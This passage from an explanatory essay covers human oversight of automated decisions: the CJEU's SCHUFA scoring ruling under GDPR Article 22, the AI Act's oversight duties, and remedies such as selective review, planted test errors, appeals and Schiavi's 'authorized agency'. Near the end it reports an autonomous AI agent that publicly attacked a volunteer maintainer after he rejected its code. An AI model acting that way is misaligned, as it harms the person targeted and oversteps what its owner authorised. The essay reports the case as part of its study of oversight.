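The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down an applicant known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and said that the lender had made the decision. The difficult question was whether a score is itself a decision under Article 22. Nobody disputed that refusing credit is serious enough for the article to apply, or that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

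In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as prohibiting such decisions in principle, so it protects people even if they do not invoke it. The law firm Michalsons reports that the court sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exception applied.

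Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that the ruling gives the scoring agency, and not just the lender, duties under Article 22. By analogy, if a recruiter's shortlists nearly always follow a vendor's scores, the vendor may be making decisions about applicants, though the court did not rule on hiring.

The court was right to look at how people use a score rather than at who signs the decision. But careful staff might also agree with a good score almost every time, so a court would need to know what they looked at and what they did when the score was wrong.

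Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

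These articles cover competence and authority, and "support" could include enough time. They do not expressly require feedback on errors or protect overseers whose employers penalise them for refusing. The trial with Pakistani doctors showed that automation bias can persist after training.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

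### Comparing the remedies

Several proposals try to supply what approvers lack, or to protect people when approval fails.

| Remedy | What it adds | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing only uncertain cases | Time | A large trial in breast screening |
| Recording a human judgment first | A view independent of the system | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Planting test errors | Feedback, and a measure of the reviewer | Indirect, from visual search |
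| Appeal to a person | Information from the person affected | Records of successful appeals |
| Naming a responsible officer | Authority, and someone to answer | Indirect, from a flight simulation |
| "Authorized agency" | Limits on the system, and a named owner | None yet |

The Swedish screening trial comes closest to showing that selective review works, because the score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. However, it sorted scans by risk, not uncertainty. Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2026 that human-AI combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, but they describe this analysis as exploratory.

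Suppose the insurer's reviewer sees only the 100 recommendations to which Cora assigns the lowest confidence. The reviewer then has almost five minutes for each and catches three quarters of the mistakes she sees. When she spent 48 seconds on every file, she caught three of the day's 12 mistakes, so the new scheme stops more only if more than four of the 12 are in the low-confidence files. If eight are, she catches six, but if only two are, she catches one or two. A model may assign high confidence to a recommendation even when it has misread a date, so the reviewer should also see a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

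A reviewer who decides before seeing Cora's recommendation has her own reasons, which she can explain to the customer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think before accepting advice, including one in which they decided first, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. However, people liked the most effective designs least. Holbrook's missile experiments also showed that people easily abandon a first judgment, so the insurer should record the reviewer's first and final judgments and check which was right when they differ.

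Planted errors help make up for the rarity of real ones. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures of cluttered objects for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans partly to keep screeners alert, and tell them afterward whether they caught the fake. An insurer could do the same with false recommendations, as long as it removed them before they reached a customer. If the reviewer caught 10 of 40, her true catch rate would probably lie between 14% and 40%, precise enough to show that she needs more time. But the insurer can plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of.

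The person appealing often knows things that neither Cora nor the reviewer does, such as when she hurt her back. An appeal can also do more than correct the decision. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) lists four remedies: correcting the error, compensating for harm, sanctioning whoever was responsible, and preventing a recurrence. To prevent a recurrence, the insurer would have to search for other claims with misread dates as well as paying this one.

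Successful Medicare Advantage appeals have presumably corrected some mistakes, but so few patients appeal that the insurer still has to check the cases nobody contests. Appeals also can't help people who have died or who don't know that a decision was wrong, such as the ninth applicant.

Naming a responsible officer could make people more careful. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias if they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Those participants were doing the task themselves, so the result does not show that holding a more distant officer responsible would have the same effect. The choice of officer also matters. A director who sets the reviewers' quotas can do something about the 48 seconds, but a reviewer who is merely given the title "oversight lead" would still take the blame for failures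 she has little power to prevent.

The last proposal concerns AI agents that act on their own. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion piece by the physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi, begins with an agent that submitted code to Matplotlib, a free programming library. When the volunteer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published an article attacking him. The agent's owner later told him anonymously that it had acted with little oversight.

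Schiavi calls his answer *authorized agency*. It has four parts:

- an *authority envelope*, which sets out what the agent may do, to whom and with what data
- a *human-of-record*, a publicly named person who authorised those limits and answers for the agent even if it exceeds them
- *interrupt authority*, that person's absolute right to stop the agent without suffering for it
- an *answerability chain*, a record that leads from each act back to the person who authorised it

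This would have given Shambaugh someone to complain to, and a limit on publishing might have prevented the attack. The proposal would do less to prevent bad decisions that the envelope permits. Cora had permission to assess claims when it misread the date, so the envelope would not have stopped the error. Schiavi reports no tests of the proposal. One person may also own thousands of agents and be unable to watch any of them.

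China has built a system that could supply part of the answerability chain. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of the organisations involved, describes how the system links each agent to a verified person or company without revealing the owner to the businesses the agent deals with. One government body knows who the owner is and another knows which agent belongs to which coded identity, so investigators need both to trace an act. This protects owners' privacy from companies, but not from a state that can compel both bodies. The paper predates the system's public launch and contains no results. He, Shan and colleagues also concede that the person identified may not be the one responsible. A company could, for example, register its agents to a junior employee who has never used them.
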